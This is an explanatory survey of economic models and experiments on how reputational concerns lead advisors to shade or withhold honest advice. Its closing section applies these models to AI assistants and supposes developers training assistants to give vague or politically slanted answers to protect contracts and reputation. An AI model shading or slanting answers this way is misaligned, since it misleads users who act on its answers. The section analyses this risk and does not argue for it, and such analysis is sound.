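The decision maker has to notice what the plan omits and hold the omission against its author, so he has to know what she could have promised to report. A researcher who leaves out the breakdown by race may be avoiding trouble or may not have thought of it. An advisor can also avoid the problem by not collecting the data. Orzach acknowledges that fear for one's reputation may discourage people from looking for facts, but his model takes as given who finds them.

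The decision maker must also believe that honest advisors will promise to publish whatever they find. The model allows the opposite belief, that only a bad advisor would make this promise on a sensitive subject. If everyone believed this and cared enough about reputation, all advisors would promise to say nothing. Orzach's full-disclosure result describes the equilibrium that is best for the decision maker, so somebody has to establish the expectation that honest advisors publish.

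Commitment can also make things worse. Orzach finds that it hurts the decision maker when advisors care little about their reputations, because a bad advisor can then choose a selective policy that suits her. Suppose the official knows his advisor is bad and always has proof, and that she doesn't care what he thinks of her. Without commitment, she shows proof whenever the programme works, so he knows that silence means it doesn't, and he is never wrong.

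Suppose a biased advisor can commit in advance to what she will reveal. Out of 100 programmes, 40 work and 60 don't. She promises to reveal 20 of the failures and say nothing about the other 80 programmes. When she is silent, the programme is equally likely to work or not, so the official is just willing to adopt it. He adopts 80 programmes instead of 40, and half of them fail. He gains nothing from a good advisor's commitment to make up for this, because a good advisor with no concern for her reputation would have disclosed everything anyway.

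Between the extremes, the honest advisor does better as reputation matters more. In Orzach's account, bad advisors follow their own selective disclosure policy when they care little about their reputations. As they care more, they sometimes choose full disclosure to look good, and beyond a certain point they always do.

### Stating a standard before the evidence arrives

The person suspected of bias may also be the one making the decision. McClellan and Rappoport (2024), in *Signaling Good Faith*, consider an official who will say yes or no after public evidence arrives. He may be a partisan, who dislikes saying yes whatever the evidence, or a non-partisan, who will say yes if the evidence meets his own private standard. Both types want to look non-partisan. Before the evidence arrives, the official can announce how strong it would have to be for him to say yes.

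One example is the approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020, when drug regulators worried about seeming to rush. The American agency named a minimum efficacy in advance, while the European agency deliberately didn't. In another example, reporters ask a senator what would persuade him to convict a president from his own party who is under investigation.

McClellan and Rappoport prove that officials say yes most often in the equilibrium where they fully reveal their standards in advance. A partisan senator who says before the evidence is known that he would convict on strong evidence improves his reputation, and he may never have to convict, because strong evidence may never turn up. If he waits until strong evidence turns up, he can look fair only by convicting. He is therefore willing to promise more beforehand than he would otherwise do afterwards. He keeps his promise because breaking it would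 reveal him as a partisan.

The outcome is the same if officials can legally bind themselves to a standard. Even if binding is optional and they might later learn something that slightly changes their preferences, they all commit, because refusing to name a standard would make them look as if they wanted to keep partisan options open.

But this remedy improves only the behavior of partisans. The non-partisan official becomes no more candid, because he behaves the same way in every equilibrium. To distinguish himself from partisans, he always says yes when the evidence is slightly weaker than his own standard requires. The results also assume that everyone cares a great deal about their reputation, and that the public sees the evidence and remembers what the official promised.

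### Declaring interests without naming names

If the decision maker could look up what every advisor wanted, Morris's problem would disappear, because an unbiased advisor would not need to misreport to avoid looking biased. A register can record financial ties and institutional loyalties, though not prejudices. Lukyanov and Salakhov (2026), in *Anonymous Accountability*, ask how much of such a register a panel of experts should publish.

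Their experts want a reputation for ability, so looking biased does them no harm in itself. Each finds it easier to report in line with her own tie, and the public eventually learns the truth. Publishing each expert's tie by name weakens her incentive to follow evidence against it. If she follows the tie and is wrong, people blame the tie and lower their opinion of her ability only slightly. When almost all experts follow their ties, this excuse cuts the reputational reward for following contrary evidence to a quarter of what it would be if ties were secret.

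Lukyanov and Salakhov propose publishing only how many experts lean each way, after all of them have filed reports under their own names. If the reports are the same, an outsider can learn as much about the truth from this count as from the full list. But nobody can use the count to excuse a particular expert, and in large panels the reward is 25% higher than under secrecy. The reward is higher than under secrecy only in panels of ten or more, and in a panel of three it is 58% of the secrecy level.

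The proposal works only if listeners can't already tell who has which tie, which is unlikely when experts' employers and funders are public knowledge.

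## Would the listener do better not to judge the advisor?

A good advisor misreports only because somebody will judge her by what she says, so a decision maker might get better advice if he could not do so. Morris tests this by comparing his game with one in which a different person makes the second decision. This person has the same preferences but saw nothing of the first period, like a journal editor's successor who never sees the old referee reports. The successor knows that some referees are biased and allows for it, but he can't tell whether a particular referee is.

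Morris finds that judging the advisor has three effects on the decision maker:

- The *discipline effect*: a bad advisor lies less, because she wants to look good. Morris's example is a racist advisor who gives less racist advice in order to seem less racist.
- The *sorting effect*: the decision maker learns something about whom to trust, and uses it in the next decision.
- The *political correctness effect*: a good advisor may lie, so today's advice gets worse.

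The first two effects help the listener and the third harms him. Sorting cannot hurt his second decision, because in the last period each type of advisor speaks the same way whatever the listener thinks of her. Morris concludes that any of the three effects can dominate, but he doesn't say how large they are. The figures below come from his formulas for the investor and his financial advisor, with signals that are right three-quarters of the time and a starting reputation of 1/2.

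### How large the three effects are

With no information, the investor's expected loss on a decision is 0.25. If the good advisor is honest and the bad one always says "buy", his expected loss is

¼ − (γ − ½)² × λ / (2 − λ)

which is 0.229 at a reputation of 1/2. (The good advisor's own figure of 0.201 was lower because she knows that she is good and he doesn't.) An investor who can't judge his advisor has this loss in both periods.

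If he judges her and good advisors stay honest, his first-period loss is the same as if he didn't judge her, but he starts the second period better informed. A quarter of advisors say "hold off", which proves that they are good, and his loss with them falls to 0.188. He trusts the other three quarters less, and his loss with them rises to 0.233 if "buy" was right and 0.243 if it was wrong. His average second-period loss is 0.225, about 0.0044 lower than if he didn't judge her. If he could see the advisor's type directly, the average would be 0.219, so one message and its outcome give him about 40% of the possible gain.

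The discipline effect is zero in this example because the bad advisor says "buy" every time. The effect appears if she cares ten times as much about the later decision as about today's, because she then lies on only about 29% of her unfavourable signals. The investor's loss today drops from 0.229 to 0.203. But she is also harder to recognise when she hides her bias, so the sorting effect shrinks to 0.0003.

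The table shows what the investor gains or loses by judging his advisor. Today's decision has a weight of x₁, and the later decision has a weight of 1.

| Situation | x₁ | Discipline | Sorting | Political correctness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good advisors honest, bad ones always lie | 1 | 0 | +0.0044 | 0 | +0.0044 |
| Good advisors honest, bad ones lie on 29% of unfavourable signals | 1 | +0.026 | +0.0003 | 0 | +0.026 |
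| Good advisors suppress a fifth of their favourable signals, bad ones always lie | 0.143 | 0 | +0.0054 | −0.0013 | +0.0041 |
| Babbling | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | −0.0017 | −0.0017 |

Judging the advisor helps the investor as long as the advisor stays honest, but hurts when it causes babbling, because the investor then learns nothing about the asset or the advisor. All the effects are small, partly because even an advisor who is certainly good and honest reduces the investor's loss only from 0.25 to 0.188. Babbling does especially little harm because it happens only when today's decision is minor. Just below the cutoff for honesty, the investor loses 0.0017 by judging, and just above it he gains 0.0044.

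So if the advisor cares only about influence, the investor should usually judge her. If he knew that a decision was too minor for her to advise him honestly, he would do better to promise to forget what she said. The promise would be hard to keep, because once he had heard "buy" he would be better off using what he had learned about her.

Morris leaves the bad advisor out of this comparison because, he reasons, someone who wants a high action is indifferent between all equilibria, since the average action is always one half. That is true of someone who doesn't yet know which type of advisor the investor will get. A bad advisor who knows her own type is not indifferent, because if the investor judges her, her "buy" in the second period leads to an average action of 0.548 instead of 0.583.

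### Who else has a stake in the advice

These figures are for an advisor who wants a good reputation only so that the same investor will listen to her later. If the advisor also fears for her career, babbling can affect very important decisions.

Suppose that today's decision matters as much as the later one, and that the advisor might babble to protect her career. The investor gains 0.0044 by judging her if she stays honest and loses 0.0208 if she babbles, so judging her is worthwhile only if the chance of babbling is below about 17%. Promising not to judge her may not help, since she may be worried about what voters or an employer will think. To prevent that worry, he would have to keep her advice from them.

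Other people may also need the information. An official who counts everyone's welfare includes their losses in his own, but an investor may have no reason to care about other people who read the same advice. In the third row of the table, he gains 0.0041 overall by judging his advisor. Anyone else who faces the same choice today and will never consult her again loses 0.0013, because good advisors suppress some of their evidence. Four such readers together lose more than he gains.

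The comparison also assumes that the advisor always comes back, but a real advisor may give up a sensitive subject entirely. If all the good advisors do this, only biased ones are left to consult, and the investor learns nothing about the later decision either. In the last row of the table, this would raise the harm of judging from 0.0017 to 0.0225, about five times the benefit of judging in the first row. So the case for not judging advisors is strongest on subjects where people would otherwise leave the discussion, which the two-period model doesn't include.

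### Judging only whether she was right

The listener could judge the advisor on some things but not others. Lukyanov and Salakhov summarise a result by the economist Andrea Prat, in a model where reputation is about ability. He found that observing what an agent does can harm the person she works for, because she will imitate what a good agent is expected to do. Observing the consequences of her actions does not cause this harm.

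A similar idea applies to the investor. Suppose that whoever makes the second decision learns whether the advisor's first message was right, but not what it was. Good advisors are right three times in four, and bad ones, who always say "buy", are right half the time. Her reputation, the probability that she is good, therefore goes from 0.50 to 0.60 if she was right and to 0.33 if she was wrong. A good advisor with a favourable signal can expect a reputation of 0.53 if she reports it and 0.40 if she suppresses it. She now has no reason to misreport, however little today's decision matters.

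A record that shows only whether the advisor was right is much less informative than a full record. Sorting is worth only 0.0006, compared with 0.0044 when the investor sees both the message and the outcome and good advisors are honest. The limited record is better only where a full record would cause babbling. It also works only if the reader doesn't know how the asset did, since if the advisor was right and the asset did well, she must have said "buy". A score averaged over many past recommendations would come closer to meeting this condition than a record of a single one.

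### Can lies help the decision maker?

In the third row of the table, sorting works slightly better when good advisors suppress some of their evidence. A good advisor remains under suspicion if she honestly says "buy" but proves that she is good if she falsely says "hold off". The listener therefore recognises more good advisors, but in this case the improvement is worth less than the information lost today.

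In *Good Lies*, Pavesi and Scotti (2019) study whether misreporting can make the decision maker better off overall. Their advisors differ in ability as well as in bias. A skilled advisor's signal is right more than half the time, an unskilled advisor's is right only half the time, and no advisor knows whether she is skilled. The decision maker chooses whether to adopt a reform, sees how it would have turned out, and then keeps or replaces the advisor. If he keeps her, her fee depends on how likely he thinks she is to be both skilled and unbiased. Biased advisors want the reform whatever the evidence. Unbiased advisors care only about their fees, so they have even less reason to be honest today than Morris's good advisor.

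Even so, all advisors can be honest in equilibrium if biased ones care enough about being kept on. An honest report is the most likely to be right, and being right is evidence of skill. If all advisors were known to be equally skilled, the unbiased advisor would always send the message that biased advisors send less often, and the only equilibrium would be babbling, where reports carry no information. So the breakdown of honest advice in Morris's model depends partly on the assumption that the decision maker is unsure only about the advisor's bias, not their skill.

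Honesty also has a disadvantage, because when biased and unbiased advisors say the same things, the decision maker learns about their skill but nothing about their bias. In the last period, a biased advisor will recommend the reform regardless, and the decision maker will have had no way to identify her.

An example calculated from their model shows the trade-off. Of 200 advisors, half are unbiased and half are biased, and half of each group are skilled. Skilled advisors get the right signal 90% of the time, and unskilled ones 50%. The decision maker keeps those who were right and replaces the others with new advisors drawn from the same mix.

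| | Recommendations right today | Chance that the next advisor is skilled and unbiased | Recommendations right in the later decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 70% | 30% | 62% |
| Biased advisors lie on half of their unfavourable signals | 65% | 31.25% | 62.5% |

Lying makes the biased advisors wrong 40% of the time instead of 30%, so the listener replaces more of them. The unbiased advisors remain honest, so he learns as much as before about their skill and keeps the same number of them. Pavesi and Scotti prove that sorting always improves when only biased advisors lie. The listener benefits overall only if the later decision matters enough, which in the example means more than ten times as much as today's, because he gives up five percentage points of accuracy now for half a point later.

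The paper proves that sorting never improves when only unbiased advisors lie, whether or not that behaviour would be stable. Suppose that biased advisors in the example are honest and unbiased ones hide a fifth of their favourable signals. Only 41 of the 50 skilled and unbiased advisors then turn out to be right, instead of 45, so the decision maker wrongly replaces more of them. The chance that his next advisor is skilled and unbiased falls to 28.5%. If both groups lie, sorting can improve only if biased advisors lie more. In this model, the political correctness effect therefore both worsens the decision maker's current advice and makes him lose good advisors.

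In an earlier draft of *Good Lies*, Pavesi and Scotti (2017) were more favourable to politically correct advice. They argued that an equilibrium in which unbiased advisors never recommend the suspect option could be better than honesty. In their example, a patient would leave any doctor who suggested a treatment that biased doctors profit from, and unbiased doctors would never suggest it. The 2019 version proves that no informative equilibrium of this kind exists.

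The helpful lies occur only when biased advisors care moderately about their careers. If they care more, everyone can be honest, and the two patterns that might have been better are no longer equilibria. Stronger career incentives can therefore make a decision maker worse off if he cares mostly about later decisions. Pavesi and Scotti give the example of a regulator who lets experts charge more for their advice. This gives biased experts more reason to be honest now, but leaves the client less able to identify them.

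They expect some lying in long relationships too. Suppose everyone were honest forever, and an advisor had been right many times in a row. One mistake would no longer get her replaced, so a biased advisor could safely recommend the reform against her evidence. They prove that it is impossible for everyone to be honest in every period if the decision maker acts only on the advisor's current reputation. The proof does not cover a patient decision maker who remembers the advisor's full history of recommendations.

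## Do people actually shade their advice in this way?

To tell whether an advisor has misreported, we need to know what she knew, and outside a laboratory we rarely do. Economists have therefore tested the theory with games in which they give the advisor her information. The experiment closest to Morris's argument is in Chung and Harbaugh's *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*. In 2011 they ran four sessions at Indiana University's business school, each with 20 undergraduates, half acting as consultants and half as clients.

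### Consultants and clients

One of two projects, A and B, is worth $10 to a client and the other is worth nothing. Each is equally likely to be the good one, and a consultant knows which it is. The client also has his own project, worth anything from $0 to $10, and only he knows its value. The consultant recommends A or B, and the client takes A, B or his own project. She earns nothing if he takes his own.

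How often clients accept a recommendation therefore measures how much they trust it. A client who fully believes the consultant expects $10 from the recommended project and always takes it. A client who learns nothing from her expects $5 from either project, so he takes one only when his own option is worth less than $5, which happens half the time.

Each session went through four versions of the game, always in the same order and with ten rounds of each:

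1. The consultant earns $8 if the client takes either A or B, and the client knows this.
2. She earns $10 for A and $5 for B, and the client knows this.
3. She has an even chance of being on either of those pay schemes, and the client doesn't know which.
4. She earns $8 for either project, but B is worth only $5 to the client when it is the good one, so he already leans towards A.

The third version reproduces the suspicion in Morris's model. A consultant who earns the same from either option, whom Chung and Harbaugh call unbiased, knows that the client may think she earns more from A.

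### How the lying unravels

Chung and Harbaugh explain why advice should break down in the third version if nobody minds lying. Suppose there are 80 consultants, 40 who are paid equally for either project and 40 who earn more from A, and that A is the good project for half of each group. The biased consultants always recommend A. If the unbiased ones are honest, 60 consultants recommend A, and 40 of them are right. The other 20 recommend B, and all of them are right. Clients therefore accept every recommendation of B but only two thirds of the recommendations of A, so an unbiased consultant earns more by recommending B even when A is better.

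If half of those who should say A switch to B, a recommendation of B becomes less reliable, but so does a recommendation of A, because fewer of the people who still make it are unbiased:

| Unbiased consultants who say B when A is better | Recommendations of A that are right | Recommendations of B that are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 of 60 (67%) | 20 of 20 (100%) |
| Half | 30 of 50 (60%) | 20 of 30 (67%) |
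| All | 20 of 40 (50%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |

Project B remains easier to sell until every unbiased consultant recommends it regardless of the facts. At that point, clients learn nothing from the advice, because each group of consultants always recommends the same project.

Advice need not collapse completely if biased consultants are in the minority. If only a quarter were biased, the lying could stop increasing once unbiased consultants misreported a third of the time. Either recommendation would then be right 75% of the time, and unbiased consultants would gain nothing by lying more. With a biased majority, advice would still collapse at these rates of pay. It could survive if biased consultants' pay for the two projects were close enough, because some of them would then admit that B was better.

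Some people's dislike of lying should also keep misreporting from spreading as far as it otherwise would. Chung and Harbaugh assume that consultants differ in how much they dislike lying, so their model predicts which way each group will lie but not how often.

### What the consultants did

The table gives behaviour in the last five rounds of the first three versions, after participants had had some practice.

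| Consultant's pay | Said A when B was better | Said B when A was better | Clients accepted A | Clients accepted B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, and the client knows | 11% | 10% | 81% | 76% |
| More for A, and the client knows | 41% | 13% | 45% | 77% |
| Equal, but the client doesn't know | 13% | 51% | 52% | 72% |
| More for A, but the client doesn't know | 56% | 19% | 52% | 72% |

(The last two rows share their acceptance rates because clients could not tell the two kinds of consultant apart.)

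Unbiased consultants recommended B when A was better 51% of the time when clients were unsure of the consultants' pay, against 10% when clients knew it was equal. The rate was higher under uncertainty in all four sessions, ranging from 38% to 58%, compared with 4% to 15% without it. Consultants falsely recommended B much less often in the first five rounds and learned the advantage of doing so over time.

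Clients were wary of A, as the theory predicts, but much less wary of B. They accepted A 52% of the time instead of 81%. They accepted B almost as often as when they knew that pay was equal, and the small drop was not statistically significant. They became more willing to accept B in the later rounds, even though unbiased consultants were lying more.

Across both groups of consultants, recommendations of A and B were each right about 66% of the time, yet clients accepted B 20 percentage points more often. A client who cared only about his average earnings would have accepted each of them 66% of the time. Clients' preference for B also kept lying profitable. In a round that counted for payment, an unbiased consultant could expect about $5.80 from recommending B and $4.20 from recommending A. If clients had been equally suspicious of both recommendations, she would have had no reason to lie.

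The consultants' recommendations were right 66% of the time, so they were still informative to clients, although the theory without lying aversion predicts that they would carry no information. Consultants varied widely in how often they lied. Seven of the 40 lied in at least 80% of the cases where they stood to gain from it, eight lied in fewer than 20%, and the rest fell in between.

Distrust lowered earnings for both clients and consultants. Over the four versions together, clients earned about $28 on average and consultants about $22. If consultants had been honest and clients had believed them, clients would have earned $37.50 and consultants $29.25.

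### How far this tests Morris

The experiment reproduces one part of Morris's argument well: an advisor with no reason to prefer A avoids recommending it because a biased advisor would recommend it. But Morris's result is surprising because his good advisor wants the decision maker to choose well, so misreporting hurts her too. Chung and Harbaugh's unbiased consultant gains equally from any sale and loses nothing when the client buys the worse project. In Morris's terms, she puts no weight on today's decision, which is the condition under which he predicts babbling. We can therefore infer little from the 51% about how often a well-meaning advisor would do the same.

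The penalty also differs, since a consultant who looks biased loses the current sale, while Morris's advisor loses influence over later decisions. Chung and Harbaugh deliberately prevented reputations from forming by keeping participants anonymous and having each consultant meet each client only once per version. Their participants therefore didn't face the harder problem of weighing a decision now against trust later.

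The evidence is also weaker than it would be with 80 independent participants. Students in a session affect one another, so Chung and Harbaugh treat each session as one observation, which leaves four. If uncertainty about pay made no difference, all four sessions would still differ in the predicted direction one time in 16, so a test that only counts sessions can't reach the usual 5% threshold. In a paired *t*-test, which also uses the size of the differences, the probability of so large a gap by chance is 0.4%, but the test relies on an assumption that Chung and Harbaugh say is not valid here. The small sample matters more for the clients. Their acceptance of B was lower under uncertainty in three sessions and higher in one, so we can't say whether people in general miss the shading or these students happened to.

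The fixed order could have distorted the results, since consultants played the third version after ten rounds in which lying towards A paid. Chung and Harbaugh acknowledge that this may explain some of the biased consultants' extra lying. It can't easily explain why unbiased consultants lied towards B, because that meant doing the opposite of what they had just learned.

### Advisors who share the listener's goal

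In Ballyk's (2025) *Strategic Communication Under Perceived Misalignment of Interests*, the advisors know they earn exactly what the decision maker earns, but he doesn't know whether the advice he receives comes from them.

A seed lies in one of three pots in a row, with a sprinkler above each pot. The seed is in pot 1 with probability 9/20, pot 2 with probability 7/20 and pot 3 with probability 4/20. A decision maker earns $16 if the sprinkler that comes on is above the seed, $13 if it is one pot away and $10 if it is two pots away. Sprinkler 1 comes on unless he accepts a recommendation to switch. The recommendation comes from an advisor who knows where the seed is with probability 1/3, and from a computer that always recommends sprinkler 3 with probability 2/3.

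If advisors were honest, the decision maker would hear "3" in 44 of 60 rounds, 40 times from the computer and 4 times from an advisor. The seed would be in pot 3 in only 12 of those 44 rounds, and in pot 1 in 18. He would earn $12.59 on average by following the advice and $13.41 by ignoring it, so he should ignore it. An advisor who knows that the seed is in pot 3 therefore does better to recommend sprinkler 2. The decision maker will accept that recommendation, and both will earn $13 instead of $10.

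As predicted, 70% of decision makers in the average round would have accepted "2" and rejected "3". But most advisors did not behave as predicted. In the first round, 21% of the 67 advisors shaded their advice optimally, and 63% reported the truth in every case. After each round, Ballyk told them how their decision maker would have responded to each recommendation, but by the twentieth round only 45% were shading optimally. The largest single group, 37% of advisors, never shaded optimally.

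Ballyk tested whether advisors were reluctant to lie by adding a round in which they could choose a recommendation for each possible strategy of the decision maker. When the decision maker would accept "2" and reject "3", 78% shaded their advice. So most advisors were willing to make a false recommendation that helped both sides, and they could work out which one to make. Ballyk concludes that they had not thought about how the decision maker would react until the design made his reaction explicit.

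Results from a second group of participants support this. Before every sixth round, Ballyk asked the group's 65 advisors to predict what decision makers would most often do. The share who predicted correctly rose from 60% at first to 88% by the end. In each round, the share who shaded optimally was between 36% and 84% higher than in the first group. Advisors who predicted correctly were also about 45 percentage points more likely to shade than those who didn't, though the two sets of advisors may differ in other ways.

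Ballyk's advisors have a different reason to shade their advice than Morris's advisor does. They have no later decision to protect, and understating the truth moves the decision maker closer to the right action now. But the experiment does measure whether well-meaning people anticipate a wary listener, which they must do before they can shade for Morris's reason. Morris's advisor has to foresee both how the listener will act now and what he will think of her later. If fewer than half of advisors foresee the listener's action after 20 rounds of feedback, the theory probably predicts too much shading where the listener's suspicion isn't visible. Its predictions may be more accurate in a public controversy, where speakers have watched others suffer for the same remark.

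### When a good reputation requires bad service

Grosskopf and Sarin's *Is Reputation Good or Bad?* (2010) looks at reputation over time. They varied whether a series of short-lived players could see one long-lived player's past choices, in games where being observed could either help or harm the long-lived player. The theory of bad reputation predicts harm for the honest mechanic, who avoids necessary engine repairs so that later customers won't think her dishonest.

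They found that reputation was seldom harmful, and that its benefits were smaller than the theory predicts. When protecting their reputation conflicted with concern for the other player, players usually acted on that concern.

This result fits the two-period model better than the total collapse in the mechanic model. An advisor who dislikes hurting the person she advises puts more weight on today's decision, and in Morris's model enough weight on it keeps her honest. But laboratory players know one another's payoffs and play for small sums, while the collapse theorem requires an extremely patient player. The result is evidence that ordinary decency can outweigh a modest reputational motive, but it doesn't show what happens when a career is at stake.

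### Students who think that others will read their answers

In these laboratory games, the truth was a fact about a project or a pot, which nobody had a personal attachment to. Braghieri (2024), in *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, studies opinions that people hold. He asked undergraduates at the University of California's Santa Barbara and San Diego campuses how strongly they agreed, from 0 to 10, with statements on sensitive subjects such as Confederate statues, trigger warnings, reparations for slavery and illegal immigration. He had used an exploratory survey to find out which answers students on campus thought more acceptable. As a check, he also included neutral statements about subjects such as import tariffs and abolishing the penny.

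For his 2021 working paper, Braghieri randomly assigned students to see one of two notices. One promised that only aggregate answers would be shared with about 200 other students and that nobody would link a student's answers to her identity. The other said that individual answers would be shared and that the student's name was already in the laboratory's system. It did not promise anonymity, and it implied that the other students might see who had given which answers. In fact, Braghieri removed the names before sharing anything. The notice was blunter in the San Diego wave, where the next screen displayed the student's first and last name, according to the paper's online appendix.

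The appendix reports a sample of 1,699 students in three waves, in 2019, 2022 and 2023. In the first wave, with 320 students, the public notice moved answers on the sensitive statements 0.24 standard deviations towards the acceptable side (a standard deviation measures how widely answers are spread). Over all three waves, the shifts on the eight sensitive statements common to every wave were modest, ranging from 0.11 to 0.33 points on the eleven-point scale and averaging about 0.2. Only the shift on racial microaggressions was clearly distinguishable from chance by itself, but all eight were in the same direction, and the combined index moved too. Answers to the neutral statements hardly changed.

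A shift of 0.2 points would be harmless if everyone had moved by the same amount, because a listener who knew this could subtract it. Braghieri shows that information is lost in two ways. One is *pooling*, when people with different opinions give the same answer. He calls the other *scrambling*, which happens when some people care more than others about how they look. A public "7" may then come from someone who privately thinks 7 or from someone who privately thinks 5, and a listener can't tell which.

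Private opinions can't be observed directly, so Braghieri measured how well the answers predicted things the notice could not have changed, such as a student's political affiliation and how much of a possible $100 prize she had offered to a related charity. He used *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. In the first wave, it was 25% to 50% lower for public answers than for private ones. Orlando's *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, an article from Braghieri's university, gives a range of 30% to 50% for the published study.

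An invented example shows how a small shift can do this much damage. Of 100 students, 50 are Democrats. Forty of the Democrats and 15 of the others agree with a statement. If five non-Democrats who disagree with it say in public that they agree, average agreement rises only from 55% to 60%. But the mutual information between a student's answer and her affiliation falls by 35%, even for a listener who knows exactly how many students are misreporting.

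Students who called themselves independents or Republicans shifted more than Democrats did. Many Democrats were already at the approved end of the scale, but their lack of room to move is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Braghieri found that the difference between the two groups was no larger on statements where more Democrats had chosen the extreme answer. In the first wave, the gap between liberal students and the rest was one and a half times as large in private as in public, so public answers made the campus look more uniform than it was.

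### Do audiences correct for it?

Braghieri ran a second experiment, with 656 students, on how people interpret their peers' answers. According to Orlando, students who had not been reminded of social image tended to take public statements as sincere.

An early version of this experiment, in the 2021 working paper, showed students the distribution of public answers and rewarded them for accurately forecasting the private average. They did this fairly well, but most did not realise that political affiliation explained whose answers had shifted. The most common guess was that white and male students had shifted more, which was wrong. Students also greatly overestimated how much certain public answers revealed about a speaker's politics.

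So listeners seem able to allow for shading on average when it is pointed out to them, but poor at judging which individuals are doing it. Chung and Harbaugh's clients similarly discounted the recommendation that looked suspect and trusted the one that looked innocent. Unlike the decision maker in Morris's model, who allows for misreporting exactly, real audiences that miss the shading will lean towards the acceptable view as well as learn less.

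Braghieri's study is strong evidence that being observed changes what people say and makes it less informative, but it is weaker evidence for Morris's mechanism. The students in the study were not advising anybody, and no reader was about to make a decision that they cared about. In Braghieri's model, people gain esteem simply from seeming to hold the approved opinion, whereas in Morris's the opinion matters only for what it suggests about the speaker's motives. A student who moves towards the approved answer may fear that others will misjudge her, like Morris's good advisor. Or she may be hiding a view that others would disapprove of, which is closer to Morris's bad advisor moderating her advice to look good.

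The manipulation was also mild, by Braghieri's own description. The anonymous responses are only a benchmark, since some students may have doubted that their answers were anonymous. On both campuses, one set of opinions is clearly the acceptable one, so the results provide little evidence about audiences that suspect bias in both directions.

### What surveys of self-censorship add

Many people say they hold back. In a Cato Institute survey, 62% of Americans agreed that the political climate stopped them from saying things they believed because others might find those things offensive. YouGov found that 57% of people in Britain sometimes keep quiet about political or social issues for fear of how others will respond.

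For *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* (2024), the psychologist Cory Clark and her colleagues surveyed 470 professors, whose job is to report evidence, about ten controversial conclusions. Those who were more confident that the conclusions were true reported more self-censorship, as we would expect if people withhold messages that could make them look biased. Tenured professors reported as much self-censorship and fear of the consequences as untenured ones.

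This survey is weaker evidence than the experiments. It records what people believe about their own silence, and nobody can check that against what they would otherwise have said. It has no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the silence comes from the audience and how much from doubt, tact or lack of interest. People who feel embattled may be more likely to respond, and may describe ordinary discretion as censorship. The confident professors may also be wrong, in which case their silence has not deprived anyone of useful evidence. Braghieri avoids most of these problems by randomly assigning which students expected an audience.

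The surveys do bear on whether people stay silent, which the experiments couldn't measure. Braghieri's participants had to choose a number and Chung and Harbaugh's had to name a project, whereas a professor can choose to stay silent.

### Politeness, fear and a dislike of lying

Someone may avoid giving an unwelcome opinion for reasons unrelated to looking biased. What would make her speak freely depends on the reason.

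Reputational shading depends on the listener's uncertainty about what the speaker wants, so it should disappear when that uncertainty does. Chung and Harbaugh isolate the effect of this uncertainty. Their unbiased consultants had the same $8 pay, the same information and the same two possible messages whether or not the client knew their pay. When the client couldn't be sure of it, their false recommendations of B rose from 10% to 51%. A fourth version of the experiment separates shading from *pandering*, which means telling the client what he already wants to hear. A panderer would do this even if the client were certain of her motives. In that version, the client knew that pay was equal but leaned towards A, and consultants falsely recommended A 62% of the time.

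People would also still be polite if listeners fully knew their motives. A colleague softens a criticism to spare someone's feelings, and will do so even for a friend who has never doubted her. Politeness usually changes only the wording, so the listener can still work out the substance, whereas a client can't recover what a consultant knows from a recommendation of the wrong project. Braghieri's sliders can't completely separate politeness from the wish to avoid looking biased, because a student may report more agreement with a statement about reparations out of consideration for those who will read the answer.

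Fear of punishment is a different motive from the one in Morris's model, where listeners only discount what a suspect advisor says and nobody wants to punish her. *Cancel Culture and Social Learning* (Marinovic, Cianciaruso and Guttman, 2022) models speakers whom listeners may attack for challenging accepted beliefs. It finds that self-censorship arises only if there is some chance that the listener gains directly from attacking dissenters. A speaker who fears attack may keep quiet even if everyone knows that she means well. Secure employment should therefore help someone who fears dismissal, but it would do nothing for an advisor who only wants listeners to trust her next time. The two motives are hard to separate in Loury's account, because the community excludes people for what their words suggest about them. Braghieri's promise of anonymity removes both motives at once, so his results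 can't show which was at work.

A dislike of lying, by contrast, keeps people honest when they would gain from shading their advice. It probably explains much of the gap between the 51% rate of false recommendations and the complete collapse that the theory predicts for people without scruples. But Chung and Harbaugh note that reluctance to misreport could instead reflect concern for the client's earnings, and an earlier draft of their paper (2017) adds fear of getting caught. Ballyk's advisors, whose false recommendation helped the decision maker, mostly made it once they had thought about him. Advisors may therefore hold back because a lie harms the listener, and that harm shrinks as listeners stop believing what they hear.

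## Does the argument apply to AI assistants?

The participants in these experiments had something to lose by looking biased. An AI assistant is a chatbot built on a *large language model*, a program that learns to write replies from large amounts of text. It has no career and usually no lasting relationship with the person asking. But the company that trains it has customers, contracts and critics, and decides which kinds of answers the training rewards.

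### Who is the advisor?

Morris's advisor has the information and also worries about her reputation. With an AI assistant, the model has the information but the developer's reputation is at stake, so the two together fill the advisor's role. The listener's role is also divided, because the person who acts on an answer is often not the person who judges it.

| Morris's model | AI assistant | Where the match is loose |
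|---|---|---|
| Advisor | The developer and its model | The one with the information isn't the one with the reputation |
| Signal | What the model's training and sources imply about the question | On questions of value there may be no fact to report |
| Decision maker | The user who acts on the answer | Officials, journalists or campaigners may do the judging |
| Bad advisor | A developer that trains in a slant whatever the evidence | A slant can also get in by accident |
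| Cost of a bad reputation | Lost contracts and users, public attacks, new laws | This cost doesn't depend on how much users lose from a worse answer |

Morris's claim that the loss is usually small offers little reassurance about AI assistants. A developer that fears losing business has the same incentive to misreport as an advisor who fears losing her job, and an official who audits an assistant is not harmed when a stranger gets a vague answer.

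A developer trains one way of answering for everybody, so it has to compare the effects of each way across all users. Suppose a million users ask a question, and a plain answer is worth one cent more to each of them than a vague one, or $10,000 in total. If the plain answer adds a 1% chance of losing a $5 million contract, the developer's expected loss is $50,000. Even a developer that valued its users' benefit as its own would then choose the vague answer. It would choose the plain one if that were worth ten cents more to each user, or $100,000 in total.

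### What the model predicts

Suppose officials think 80 of 100 developers are neutral and the other 20 train their assistants to always give the answer one political camp likes. On the factual questions the officials ask, the camp's answer is correct half the time, and neutral assistants are right nine times in ten.

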